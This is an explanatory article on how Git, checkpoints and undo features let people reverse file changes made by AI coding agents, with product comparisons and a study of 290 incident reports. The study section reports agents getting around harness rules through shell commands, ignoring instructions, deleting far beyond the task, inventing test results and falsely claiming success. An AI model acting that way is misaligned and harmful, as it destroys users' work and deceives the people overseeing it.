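# Rollback and undo as a safety mechanism for AI agents that modify files

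## How does version control let a person undo an agent's changes?

Rollback can limit the harm that an AI agent does to files. A program keeps earlier versions of the files, and if the agent's changes turn out to be wrong, a person or the agent itself can restore one. Agents now write, move and delete files on people's own computers, often faster than anyone can read the changes, so being able to undo them matters more than it did when people made every edit by hand. Programmers already used version control software for this purpose. It records the history of a set of files, and the most widely used program is Git. How much a person can recover after an agent's mistake often depends on what Git had recorded before the mistake.

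### Agents and the two ways they change files

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called the harness, gives it tools, carries out its tool calls and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. A tool call is a short structured request, for example to read a file, replace a line or run a command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude as the model and Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, as the harness, which supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses the word in much the same sense and also counts Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a harness. To fix one bug, a coding agent may make dozens of calls in sequence to read code, edit it, run the tests and edit again.

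The model can change a file with a built-in editing tool or a shell command. With an editing tool, the harness writes to the file. It has the file's name and the new text beforehand, so it can save a copy of the file first. With a shell command, the harness passes a line of text to the operating system. That command may delete a folder or start a script that rewrites a thousand files, and the harness gets no list of what changed. As a result, Claude Code's rewind function undoes edits made with its editing tools, but Anthropic lists changes made by shell commands among the function's limitations.

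Git compares the files on disk with the versions it has stored, so it shows the same differences whether an editing tool, a shell command or a person changed the files. But it can restore only what somebody stored in it beforehand.

### What Git stores

A Git repository consists of the project folder, where people and agents edit files, and a hidden folder named `.git`, which holds the history. Each entry in the history is a commit, a permanent snapshot of the project with a message and a link to the commit before it. A branch is a line of development, stored as a name that points to the newest commit on that line and moves forward with each new one. A pointer called HEAD marks the current branch, and for most purposes HEAD means the last commit on it.

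Git collects the content of the next commit in the index, which sits between the folder and the history. The command `git add` copies a file into the index as it is at that moment, and `git commit` turns the index into a commit. If someone edits the file after `git add` and then commits without adding it again, the commit contains the older text, as Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* shows. A file can exist in three versions at once, in the folder, the index and the last commit.

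Git tracks a file if the last commit or the index contains it. Every other file in the folder is untracked, and Git leaves it out of commits until someone adds it. According to *Staging and Committing*, a Kansas State University course text, an untracked file does not exist in the repository, so nobody can restore it from there after a deletion. Ignored files are untracked files that match a pattern in a file named `.gitignore`. Git does not add them automatically or list them as untracked. Most of them are logs and build output that a program can generate again. But projects also commonly ignore a file named `.env` because it holds passwords and access keys, which do not belong in a shared history, and it can be one of the more painful files to lose.

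Many projects also have a second repository on another machine, often at a hosting service such as GitHub. The command `git push` sends new commits to this remote copy, and `git clone` downloads every committed version of every file from it. If an agent deletes the project folder along with `.git`, a fresh clone restores everything up to the last push. It can't restore uncommitted work or unpushed commits, because the remote copy never received them.

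According to *Undoing Things*, a chapter of Git's official handbook, "anything that is committed in Git can almost always be recovered". Work that was never committed probably can't be recovered if it is lost.

### What each command brings back

A person can usually repair one or two damaged files with `git restore`. By default, the command overwrites the file in the project folder with the version in the index, and it also brings back deleted tracked files. According to Git's manual, the `--source` option restores the file from any commit the person names. The command overwrites files without a confirmation prompt, so any uncommitted edits in the same file are lost along with the damage.

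`git reset` moves a whole branch back to an earlier commit, and its options determine what else changes. Suppose a file has version A in the folder, B in the index and C in the last commit, and a person resets the branch to an older commit that contains version D. With `--soft`, only the branch moves, so the folder keeps A and the index keeps B. With `--mixed`, the default, the index changes to D and the folder keeps A. With `--hard`, both the index and the folder change to D. After a `--hard` reset, version C survives in the abandoned commit, B survives at most as an unnamed object that an expert might recover from the repository, and A is lost. The Git handbook chapter *Reset Demystified* calls `--hard` "one of the very few cases where Git will actually destroy data". According to Git's current manual, it may also overwrite untracked files. A safer option, `--keep`, would abort the reset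 in this example because the file has local changes.

`git reset --hard` is riskier when a person and an agent share a folder. Git does not record who made an uncommitted change, so a user who runs the command to remove an agent's bad edits also loses their own uncommitted work.

If the agent has already committed its changes, `git revert` is usually the better choice. It adds a new commit that reverses an earlier one, so the history stays intact and later commits stay in place. This suits a branch that other people have already downloaded, since removing commits they already have causes trouble. According to Git's manual, the folder must have no uncommitted changes before the revert starts. The command also works on whole commits, so if one commit mixes the agent's edits with a person's, reverting it removes both. If later commits changed the same lines, the revert can produce a conflict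 that someone has to resolve by hand.

`git stash` sets uncommitted changes aside and returns the folder to the last commit, and `git stash apply` brings them back. After a doubtful agent run, it clears the changes as a hard reset would, but keeps a copy the user can look at later. By default it leaves untracked files in place. Git's manual lists the options `-u`, which includes them, and `--all`, which also includes ignored files. Git's normal safety mechanisms cannot recover a stash deleted by mistake, though a search for leftover objects sometimes can.

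The last resort for recovering lost commits is the reflog, a local record of where each branch pointed and when. The Git handbook chapter *Maintenance and Data Recovery* gives an example with five commits. A hard reset to the third removes the newest two from the project's log, but the reflog still lists their identifiers, and creating a new branch at the newest one brings both back. According to Git's manual, Git discards reflog entries after 90 days by default, or after 30 if the current branch no longer leads to the commit. The reflog cannot recover uncommitted edits because it records only the movements of branches and HEAD.

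The same chapter then shows how to delete the reflog with a single shell command, since it is only a set of files in `.git/logs`. `git fsck`, which checks the repository's stored objects, still finds the lost commit afterwards. But an agent with shell access could also delete the reflog, or all of `.git`. Local history protects against an agent that damages only the project files. The user needs a copy that the agent cannot write to in case it damages the history too.

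### One example with four files

Suppose a project has four files. `report.md` is committed and unchanged. `budget.csv` was committed last week, but its owner edited it this morning and hasn't committed the changes. `notes.txt` is new and untracked, and `.env` is ignored and contains a database password. The owner asks an agent to tidy the folder, and the agent runs a shell command that deletes all four files.

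The owner then types `git restore .`, which restores every tracked file in the folder. `report.md` comes back whole, and `budget.csv` comes back as it was last week, without the morning's edits. If the owner had run `git add budget.csv` at noon, Git would have restored the noon version from the index. The other two files do not come back because Git never had a copy of them. A text editor that still has `notes.txt` open, or a separate backup program, may have a copy.

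Committing just before the run changes the result, but only for the files the commit includes. `git commit -a` includes only changes to tracked files, so it would save the morning's edits but miss `notes.txt`, which is untracked. Running `git add .` before `git commit` includes that file too.

| File | No commit before the run | `git commit -a` before the run | `git add .` and `git commit` before the run |
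|---|---|---|---|
| `report.md` (committed) | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| `budget.csv` (uncommitted edits) | Last week's version | This morning's version | This morning's version |
| `notes.txt` (untracked) | Nothing | Nothing | Whole |
| `.env` (ignored) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The `.env` file stays lost in every column. The owner could force Git to add it, but then the password would be in the history, every clone would copy it, and removing it would mean rewriting every commit since. Keeping a copy outside the project folder is simpler. The owner could also run `git stash --all` and then `git stash apply` before the agent starts, which saves all four files and puts them straight back, but also stores any build output the project ignores.

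Committing before the run also separates the agent's changes from the owner's. Until the owner starts editing again, every difference between the folder and the last commit is the agent's doing. The owner can review those changes separately and run `git reset --hard` without losing their own work that Git tracks. Someone has to remember to commit before each run, so many agent products now save checkpoints automatically.

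### Letting the agent act and checking afterwards

With good recovery, a user can let an agent work, look at the outcome, and undo it if it is bad. The more cautious arrangement is approval in advance, in which the user reads each proposed step and accepts or rejects it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code* web page, for example, the agent needs explicit permission before it modifies files or runs commands.

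*GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues for the second arrangement, which it calls "post-facto validation". To approve a command in advance, the paper argues, a person has to work out from the code what it will do, which is notoriously hard. Looking at what the command did is often much easier. The paper compares this to baking, where one learns more from tasting the cake than from checking the recipe. It acknowledges that the comparison does not always hold, and that for an audit report, for example, it may be better to check the process.

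They also think it is not enough to run the agent in a container, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. Users often want the agent to change their real system, and isolation does not ensure that the result is what the user meant.

If people check an agent's actions only afterwards, any mistake they find has already happened. Patil and colleagues therefore propose two safeguards. The system should offer undo for actions that can be reversed, and for the rest it should limit the possible damage in advance, mainly by restricting what the agent can access. For example, a user might accept the risk that the agent sends a pizza to the wrong address but still deny it access to their bank account.

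GoEx, a system built by Patil and colleagues, runs actions that a language model proposes and has two methods for undoing changes to files. The first uses Git, which cannot record changes outside its repository's folder, so GoEx confines the agent's file operations to that folder. Git's records also take up storage, so by default GoEx uses Git LFS, an extension for large files, when the folder is above 200 megabytes. In the second method, the model writes an undo command for each action, and GoEx tries the pair on a copy of the folder to check whether the contents return to what they were. Patil and colleagues present this method as trading guarantees for performance. The guarantee is weaker because the model also writes the test, and if it has misunderstood what its action does, the test may repeat the misunderstanding.

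Undo is much older than agents. Word processors and drawing programs have long let users step back through their last actions, and databases group changes into transactions, which either take effect together or not at all. GoEx borrows directly from databases. Undo in a word processor is a less exact comparison, because the user has just made the change and can see it on the screen. An agent's user may come back to hundreds of changes the agent made, and has to find out that one is wrong before undoing it. *GOEX* is a design proposal and does not measure how often users find such errors.

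Makers of agents have since used this argument to promote their products. *Checkpoints*, a documentation page for the coding agent Cline, recommends letting the agent move fast and rolling back when something goes wrong, and concludes that "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero." Cline takes a snapshot of the project files whenever it modifies a file or runs a command, which is far more often than most people commit. Even so, the claim can be true only of mistakes that somebody notices and that affect only files in the snapshot.

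### Three conditions for exact restoration

Under the stricter definition in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an agent's action is fully reversible only if it meets three conditions. First, a version history or a copy made before the action must contain the full earlier state. Second, the person or agent restoring that state must already be able to write it back without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

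Version control mostly helps meet the first condition, and even that one fails easily. Without a commit before the run, only `report.md` of the four files meets it. The second condition depends on permissions. If the company's nightly backup contains `notes.txt` but only an administrator can open the backup, the file is recoverable in the everyday sense, but its owner cannot restore it alone. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an audit log can meet the first condition but neither of the others, since a full record of the changes doesn't give anyone the ability to reverse them.

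Git can do nothing about the third condition. Suppose the agent, instead of deleting `.env`, had committed it and pushed it to a public repository. The owner could remove the commit within a minute and restore every file exactly, but anyone who had downloaded the repository in that minute would still have the password. The only remedy left is compensation, a further action that makes up for an effect nobody can erase. In this case, that means changing the password.

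## How do coding agents save and restore checkpoints?

An automatic checkpoint can restore work that was never committed to Git, but only if the coding agent copied the affected files before they changed. Agents differ in what they copy and when. The simplest design copies only the file the agent is about to edit, just before the edit.

### Copies taken before each built-in edit

According to Anthropic, Claude Code backs up a file before changing it with its Write, Edit or NotebookEdit tool. It groups these backups into checkpoints, one for each user message that starts a turn. Rewinding to a checkpoint undoes every change those tools have made since. A turn may contain dozens of edits, and the user cannot rewind to a point in the middle of it.

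Claude Code keeps the copies outside the project, in a folder named `.claude` in the user's home directory, so they survive if an agent deletes the project folder and its Git history. An agent with shell access to the home directory could delete them too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes a session's copies about 30 days after it last saved one. Users can change the 30-day period, and Anthropic's *claude directory* also describes a command, `claude purge`, that deletes one project's copies at once. A rewind to a checkpoint whose copies are gone can fail with the message "No files were restored".

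The editor version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, works in much the same way. According to Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*, dated 17 November 2026, Kiro copies a file each time one of its built-in tools modifies that file, and marks a checkpoint in the chat at each prompt. It also has a Revert button that undoes only the latest turn's file changes.

### One rewind in Claude Code

`budget.csv` from the earlier example contains this morning's uncommitted edits when its owner asks Claude Code to switch the budget from dollars to euros. The model replaces every "USD" with "EUR" without converting the amounts.

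1. The owner sends the prompt, and Claude Code creates a checkpoint for it.
2. The model calls the Edit tool with the file's name, the text to replace and the new text.
3. Before writing anything, Claude Code saves a copy of `budget.csv`, including the morning's edits.
4. Claude Code writes the new text to the file.
5. The owner notices the mistake, types `/rewind` or presses Esc twice, and picks the prompt from a list.
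6. The menu offers to restore the files, the conversation or both, and the owner chooses both.
7. Claude Code puts the saved copy back, takes the conversation back to that point and returns the original prompt to the input field, where the owner can reword it.

The rewind restored the file to its state just before the prompt, including the morning's edits. `git restore` would have brought back last week's version. If the model had also created a new file with the Write tool, the rewind would have deleted it.

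### The same edit through the shell

Now suppose the model makes the same replacement by running `sed -i 's/USD/EUR/g' budget.csv`. The program `sed` replaces text, and the option `-i` makes it write the result back into the same file. Claude Code passes this command to the shell, which runs `sed`. Only the editing tools save copies for checkpoints, and none of them ran, so the checkpoint for the prompt exists but contains no copy of `budget.csv`.

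If nothing else changed after that prompt, the rewind menu leaves out its two options for restoring files, which hints to the owner that something is missing. The menu is more misleading if the model changed, for example, `report.md` with the Edit tool and `budget.csv` with `sed`. It then offers to restore the files but restores only `report.md`, so `budget.csv` keeps the wrong currency. The owner has to fall back on Git, which has only last week's version.

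The exception is a file that an editing tool has already modified in the main conversation. Claude Code is tracking that file, so a rewind can also undo what `sed` did to it. Whether a rewind can undo a shell command's change may therefore depend on which tool the model used some prompts earlier, which few users are likely to keep track of.

To be sure of having a copy of every file a shell command changes, a harness must save the whole project before the command starts, or the file system must record every write. A harness could instead try to work out which files to save by reading the command. That is feasible for `sed -i`, where the command includes the file's name, but a command such as `python fix_currency.py` includes only the script's name, and which files the script changes may be determined only while it runs.

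Ordinary programming work often runs into this gap. Conductor's *How we built checkpointing*, a blog post from the maker of an app for running several coding agents on a Mac, describes a user who asks Claude Code or Cursor, another coding agent, for a new feature. The agent installs a package, generates a database migration (a script that changes the layout of a database), writes some code and adds its changes to the index. When the user returns to the earlier checkpoint, the code in `main.ts` reverts, but the migration and the changes to the file that lists exact package versions remain, and the index still contains the abandoned code. Conductor sells a competing feature, but Anthropic's documentation confirms the cause, and Kiro's documentation lists the same gap.

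### Subagents and external tools

A subagent is a second agent that the main one starts to handle part of a task. Anthropic says that Claude Code usually doesn't record subagents' edits in the session's checkpoints, although the harness performs edits made with the Edit tool and could save a copy. If a subagent changes `budget.csv` with that tool, a rewind leaves "EUR" in the file, and Anthropic tells users to revert such edits with Git. The exception is a skill (a reusable set of instructions) that runs in the foreground as a fork of the conversation. Its edits happen during the user's turn, and a rewind undoes them as usual. By default, such skills run in the background, and a rewind doesn't undo their edits.

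Checkpoints can also miss changes made by external tools, for much the same reason they miss changes made by `sed`. Many agents can call tools in separate programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them. If the model calls an MCP spreadsheet tool to change the currency, the harness sends the request and receives a reply, but the other program writes the file. Kiro's checkpoints don't track changes made by MCP tools, according to its documentation. In Claude Code, only the built-in editing tools trigger a copy, so a file changed only by an MCP tool has no copy.

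When rewinding, Claude Code also skips files that are links and reports how many it skipped. A link is a name that leads to a file also stored under another name, and the package manager pnpm puts many of them into a project. Before version 2.1.216, a rewind wrote and deleted through these links.

### Shadow repositories

A product can save the whole project folder instead of predicting which files will change, and Git already stores such snapshots efficiently. The product commits the folder's state to a shadow repository, separate from the user's own, so checkpoint commits stay out of the user's project history.

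Cline stores its snapshots this way, one after every tool use. If Cline runs the `sed` command, the user can restore the previous checkpoint, in which `budget.csv` still contains "USD". Three edits in a row produce three checkpoints, so the user can also go back to the middle of a turn, which Claude Code doesn't allow. According to Cline, the checkpoints include files that the user's own repository doesn't track, and they persist when the user closes the editor. Checkpoints take up storage and time. Cline suggests turning them off if they slow down work on a very large repository, where an agent's mistake may also be harder to repair by hand.

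Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, limits the disk space its checkpoints use. According to the company's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, all projects share one shadow repository in the user's home directory, so Git stores identical files only once. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and 500 megabytes in total, skips files above 10 megabytes and folders with more than 50,000 files, and by default deletes the checkpoints of projects it hasn't touched for seven days. An earlier version had no working clean-up, so its storage could grow without limit. Checkpoints are now off by default, partly because most users never restore one. Users who haven't turned them on will have no checkpoint to restore the first time something goes wrong.

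Hermes saves a checkpoint before its own file tools run and before certain shell commands, including `rm`, `mv`, `sed -i` and `git reset`. It saves at most one checkpoint per folder per turn. The published list of commands does not include Python scripts that rewrite files, so running one would not trigger a checkpoint by itself, though an earlier action in the same turn might already have done so.

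The restore command can also miss changes that Hermes made through the shell. To protect the user's edits, `/rollback` by default skips any file whose content differs from what Hermes last wrote with its file tools. By the documented rules, if Hermes changed `budget.csv` with `sed -i`, `/rollback` could skip the file and list it among the user's "hand-edits", even though the checkpoint would contain the old version. Adding `--all` restores it, along with every file the user edited. If Hermes has not yet written any file in the project with its file tools, `/rollback` restores everything even without `--all`.

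Kiro's command-line version also uses a shadow repository, although its editor does not. Kiro's *Checkpointing*, dated 18 November 2025, describes a temporary repository that Kiro deletes when the session ends, so users can't use it to undo mistakes they discover later. Kiro saves a checkpoint for each turn and smaller ones for the individual tool calls within it. A normal restore brings back changed and deleted files but keeps files created since the checkpoint, while the `--hard` option deletes those newer files. A year later, Kiro's newer page still lists the feature as experimental.

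Snapshots don't always include every file in a folder. Bob, IBM's coding agent, also takes snapshots separately from the user's version control, before it modifies files. According to IBM's *Rollback*, these snapshots leave out anything that matches `.gitignore`, along with `.env` files, databases, logs, images and archives. If Bob deleted the four files in the earlier example, restoring a snapshot would not bring back `.env`.

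### Checkpoints in the user's own repository

Aider, an open-source coding agent, makes ordinary Git commits in the user's repository, which the user can see in the project's history and reverse with any Git tool. According to OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, a comparison of several coding agents, Aider's own `/undo` command reverts only the most recent commit that Aider made, and users can't repeat it to step back through several turns. The command won't run if the commit added a new file or if the user has pushed the commit to a remote repository.

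Conductor wanted a complete record without extra commits in the visible history. It considered `git stash`, but one form of the command leaves out untracked files, and another would have briefly altered the user's files on every turn. It settled on hidden references, which are names that point to commits, as branches do, but don't appear in Git's usual list of branches.

At the start and end of each turn, Conductor records the current commit, the index and the contents of the folder, including untracked files. It loads the folder's contents into a temporary index to leave the user's index unchanged. It then writes the identifiers of all three records into the message of a new commit and stores a reference to that commit under `.git/refs/conductor-checkpoints`. A restore can therefore also recover which changes the user had staged. Conductor's post does not mention ignored files.

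These snapshots record what changed between two moments, regardless of who changed it. So if two agents work in the same folder at once, Conductor cannot undo one agent's work and keep the other's. It recommends giving each agent a separate workspace. A command that deletes `.git` also removes any checkpoints stored inside it, along with the project's history.

### Snapshots of the whole project and its database

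Replit hosts the whole development environment, so its checkpoints can include more than a program on the user's laptop could easily save. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint includes the project files, installed packages, configuration, the conversation with the agent and the contents of the connected database. Each checkpoint also creates a matching Git commit.

The agent creates checkpoints at milestones, for example after it finishes a feature or before it tries to fix a serious error. Milestones are easier to understand than a list of fifty tool calls, but they may be far apart. If the agent damages a file between two milestones, rolling back to the earlier one also removes the good work it has done since. A user who goes back too far can roll forward to a later checkpoint, as long as they haven't made new changes after the rollback.

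A Replit rollback does not restore the database by default, so the user has to select it each time. Otherwise, the older code may be incompatible with the database's current layout. The option covers only the development database. The production database, which the live app's customers use, has a separate recovery procedure.

The table compares the documented behaviour of these products. Only Kiro's pages carry a date.

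| Product | What triggers a checkpoint | Where it is | How long it lasts | Is the conversation restored? | Documented gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Each prompt, with copies before built-in edits | `.claude` in the home directory | Last 100 per session, about 30 days | If the user chooses | Shell commands, most subagents, other sessions, links |
| Kiro editor (17 November 2026) | Each prompt, with copies at built-in edits | No location given | No period given | Yes | Shell commands, MCP tools, edits outside the agent |
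| Cline | Every tool use | Shadow repository | Across editor sessions, no limit given | If the user chooses | None listed, but slow in very large repositories |
| Hermes | Built-in edits and listed shell commands, once per folder per turn | Shadow repository in the home directory | 20 per project, 7 days after last use | Usually the last turn only | Containers, nested repositories, large files |
| Kiro command line (18 November 2025) | Each turn and tool call | Temporary shadow repository | Until the session ends | Yes | Files outside the working folder |
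| Aider | Aider's own edits | Ordinary commits in the user's repository | As long as the Git history | No, `/undo` reverts a commit | New files, pushed commits, earlier turns |
| Conductor | Start and end of each turn | Hidden references in the user's repository | No period given | Yes | Separating two agents in one folder |
| Replit | Milestones in the agent's work | Replit's service, with a Git commit | No period given | Yes | Production database, and the development one unless selected |

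### Restoring the conversation along with the files

If a restore puts back only the files, the conversation still records the edits as done, and the model may build on code that no longer exists. Kiro therefore rewinds both together. But rewinding the conversation may also remove useful information, such as why the last attempt failed, and the model may then repeat the mistake. Cline lets the user choose. It recommends restoring only the files when the discussion was productive, and both when the agent misunderstood the request from the start.

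Restoring both can also leave the conversation inconsistent with the files if the checkpoint missed a change. In the mixed turn described above, Claude Code restores `report.md` and removes the later messages, including the one with the `sed` command. `budget.csv` still contains "EUR", but the command that put it there is no longer in the conversation.

Anthropic's Agent SDK is a toolkit for developers who build their own agents on Claude Code. The developer has to switch on file checkpointing. Rewinding the files leaves the conversation intact, and the developer's program then has to tell the model that the files have changed.

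These differences can be easy to miss because the commands have similar names. In Claude Code, `/rewind` can restore files. In Kiro's command-line version, `/rewind` starts a new conversation from an earlier turn without changing any files. In Hermes, `/undo` rewinds only the conversation, and `/rollback` restores files. Someone who switches products and types the familiar command after an accident may rewind the conversation without restoring the damaged files.

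In Google's Gemini CLI, according to Google's *Checkpointing*, a restore brings back the files and the conversation, then proposes the original tool call again so that the user can run, change or ignore it. Checkpointing is off by default.

### OpenAI's withdrawn undo command

Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, had an undo command for a few months, according to the project's public code history. In September 2025, OpenAI's *git tooling for undo* added "ghost commits", which saved the project's state in the user's repository without any branch or other reference pointing to them. Codex could restore the files from a ghost commit with `git restore`. OpenOxide's comparison called this the most robust of the undo systems it examined because the snapshots included untracked files.

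The command could also destroy a user's work, because it restored the Git index along with the files and so discarded changes staged for the next commit. A fix of 19 December 2025, */undo destructively interacts with git staging*, made it leave the index alone. OpenAI soon withdrew the command anyway. *un-ship undo* disabled it and turned the feature off by default, and *drop undo from the docs* removed it from the documentation. OpenAI gave no reason in the message on the change that disabled the command. Vaughan wrote in *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* in April 2026 that undo had caused more problems than it solved, which fits the December bug but is an outsider's explanation. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI's *Remove ghost snapshots* deleted the underlying mechanism. Old configuration files still load, but undo now only reports that it is unavailable.

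OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists no command for restoring files. It does list `/diff`, which shows all changes including untracked files, `/review`, which asks Codex to examine them, and `/fork`, which copies the conversation into a new thread. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* doesn't mention a new restore command in the Codex releases from late October to 18 November 2026. But in *"Undo" and "Review" buttons missing from codex extension for vscode*, a user of the extension for the VS Code editor describes relying on an Undo button that has since disappeared.

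Some Codex users want the `/undo` command back. In */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, one user argues that undo is useful for removing misleading material from the conversation as well as for repairing files. The same user reports that Eric Traut of OpenAI answered an earlier request by saying that people commit with Git or ask Codex to undo its own work. If the user asks Codex instead of returning to a commit, the model has to reconstruct the old text from whatever remains in the conversation or the repository, and may make mistakes. Another participant wrote a small add-on that restores both the code and the chat.

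### A report of an undo that restored nothing

In July 2026 a user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, described a failed undo on Google's developer forum. According to _Z11, in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, the agent was reorganising firmware when it ran a Python command to edit many files at once. The command opened each file for writing before reading it, which emptied the file and left nothing to read. It damaged about 54 source files, many of which shrank to a single newline character, and Git showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines.

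The user then chose "Undo changes up to this point", which had no visible effect and produced no error message. Restoring the project from Git brought the files back but lost the uncommitted work. The agent had reported a successful build, but that build ran before the destructive command, so it could not have detected the damage.

This is one user's account, and the post leaves out the project's code and other identifying details. A respondent on the forum said the problem could not be reproduced and asked for the prompt, the version and any logs. A Python command did the damage, so Antigravity's checkpoints may have recorded only edits made with its built-in tools, but the post does not establish what had been saved. _Z11 asked Google to make Antigravity create a checkpoint before every batch edit, stop the agent when many files suddenly shrink, and report the reason when an undo fails.

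## How often can the damage be undone in practice?

The report of a failed undo in Antigravity comes from one user. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, in what they call the first systematic study of the problem. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without asking for approval.) In 40% of the cases where the outcome was clear, users could not fully recover. The researchers also built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so they have a stake in showing that existing protections fall short.

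### How the researchers collected and labelled the reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most, 205, are GitHub issues, the public pages where users report problems with a program. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

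The reports cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28). These counts aren't a safety ranking, because a product with more users or a busier public bug tracker can get more reports even if its agent makes fewer mistakes.

The researchers sorted the reports by how much harm each one established. They counted 158 incidents, in which harm had occurred; 49 exploits, in which someone had demonstrated a way to attack the agent; and 83 weaknesses, which were flaws with no demonstrated impact. The figures on damage and recovery cover only the 207 incidents and exploits. Almost a quarter of these cases are demonstrated attacks, and most of the rest are the kind of accident that checkpoints are meant for.

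The researchers read 100 reports themselves to define the labels, and an agent then labelled all 290. They compared its labels for the first 100 with their own, reviewed its output by hand and refined the definitions as they went. Their description of the method doesn't include how often the agent's labels matched theirs. That matters little for a clear case such as a wiped drive, but more for a borderline one, such as whether a user lost all or only some of their data.

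### What happened in the 207 cases

| Question | Share of the cases with a known answer |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote wrong content to files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Did the harm reach outside the project? | Yes in 42% (system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
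| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

In the earlier example of four files, restoring `report.md` would count as easy, losing the morning's edits to `budget.csv` as a partial loss, and losing `notes.txt` as a total loss. Recovery from a backup usually counts as substantial effort.

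Some of the 40% may be leaks rather than lost files. The paper notes that nobody can make an attacker unread a leaked password, and leaks make up 17% of the cases. Even a complete checkpoint can't undo a leak.

Agents did more harm by overwriting files than by deleting them. They replaced working code with placeholder text, cut files to zero bytes or put generated data where real data had been. An overwritten file is harder to notice than a missing one because it keeps its name, but a saved copy restores both equally well.

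The agents did not reliably warn users of damage. In one report, an agent erased a file and immediately stated that no problems had occurred. In others, agents claimed to have fixed bugs that were still there, or made up test results or recovery steps. A user who relied on the agent's closing summary to decide whether to restore a checkpoint would often have kept the damage.

### What the percentages leave out

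Each percentage excludes cases where the answer to that question was unknown, so the rows of the table cover different sets of cases. The 68% of agents that carried on and the 83% of users who noticed at once therefore can't be combined into a share of users who caught what their agent had missed. The missing cases can also change the percentages considerably. Suppose the reports had made the outcome clear in 150 of the 207 cases. Then 40% would mean 60 cases, and the share among all 207 could be as low as 29%, if the users in all the unclear cases recovered fully, or as high as 57%, if none of them did.

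It is hard to tell whether the damage was undone in most of the unknown cases. Someone who repaired it in a minute may not bother to say so. But people also tend to write bug reports when they are most upset, which may be before they have checked their backups.

A larger problem is that serious failures are more likely to be reported publicly. A user who recovers a deleted file with `git restore` usually has no reason to post about it, while one whose drive was wiped may write to the agent's maker, a forum and a newspaper. Disasters are therefore over-represented, and the share of all agent mistakes that people can't undo is probably well below 40%. The study also has no count of the runs that went well, so it can't show how often agents cause harm.

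The figure for noticing is skewed in the other direction, because a bad change that nobody notices is never reported. The 8% of cases in which the affected user never noticed are in the study only because security researchers reported them, and they typically involve the silent theft of passwords or keys. The true share of users who notice at once must be lower than 83%, but these reports don't show by how much.

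Most of the reports also come from people who use GitHub and so probably use Git. Someone who asks an agent to sort family photos is less likely to have a version history, and may lose more from the same mistake. But these users often keep their documents in a cloud service that saves old versions automatically.

### Why so much of the harm escaped the existing protections

In 42% of the cases with a known scope, some of the harm was outside the project folder. One agent corrupted the settings file while installing an MCP server and then deleted the file, which erased the settings and access tokens for every server. Another agent tried to fix one missing file and removed all the programs the user needed to compile code. Many of the checkpoints described earlier cover only the project folder, so they could not have undone this damage.

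Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes across all 290 reports, and a report could have several. They found a failure of the model in 168 reports, of the harness in 218 and of the user's review in 105. In 77 reports, the agent used the shell to get around a rule on the built-in tools. For example, when the harness refused to let it delete a file with a built-in tool, it could run `rm` instead. Many checkpoints also fail to record changes made by shell commands, so restoring a checkpoint may not undo the damage.

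Some of the model's errors were small but did a lot of damage. One agent, trying to delete a file named `~`, left out the characters that make the shell treat the name literally. The shell interpreted `~` as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. In 50 reports, the agent understood the task but went too far. For example, one user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code.

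Telling the agent to be careful was not a reliable safeguard. In 56 reports, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 of these, and in 28 the harness had dropped the instruction when shortening a long conversation (some reports show both problems). An agent told to "commit before you delete anything" could therefore do so early in a session but stop later.

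Approval prompts did not reliably protect files when rollback couldn't. In 80 reports, the agent acted on automatic approval, often because the user had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the user saw a prompt, but it showed a command such as `python3 setup.py`, from which the user couldn't tell what the script would do to the files.

All of these reports predate April 2026, and models and harnesses have changed since then. Three widely reported cases from autumn 2026 are a more recent but much smaller sample, and their outcomes were very different.

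### 48,000 files and a damaged Git history

A developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (25 September 2026). That is about 470 files a second, too fast for anyone watching to have stopped it.

The developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Most of the work went well. One job was to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions, which are entries in a Windows folder that lead to another folder. A program that doesn't check for junctions treats them as ordinary folders. To delete a folder, a program normally goes into each subfolder and deletes its contents, but when it reaches a junction it should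 remove only the link. In this case, the deletion continued through the junctions into the live files.

The project had a Git repository, but the incident also corrupted the object database, where Git keeps the content of every commit. SC Media UK describes the file history as unrecoverable. Other Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup, which he or she could have cloned to restore the pushed commits.

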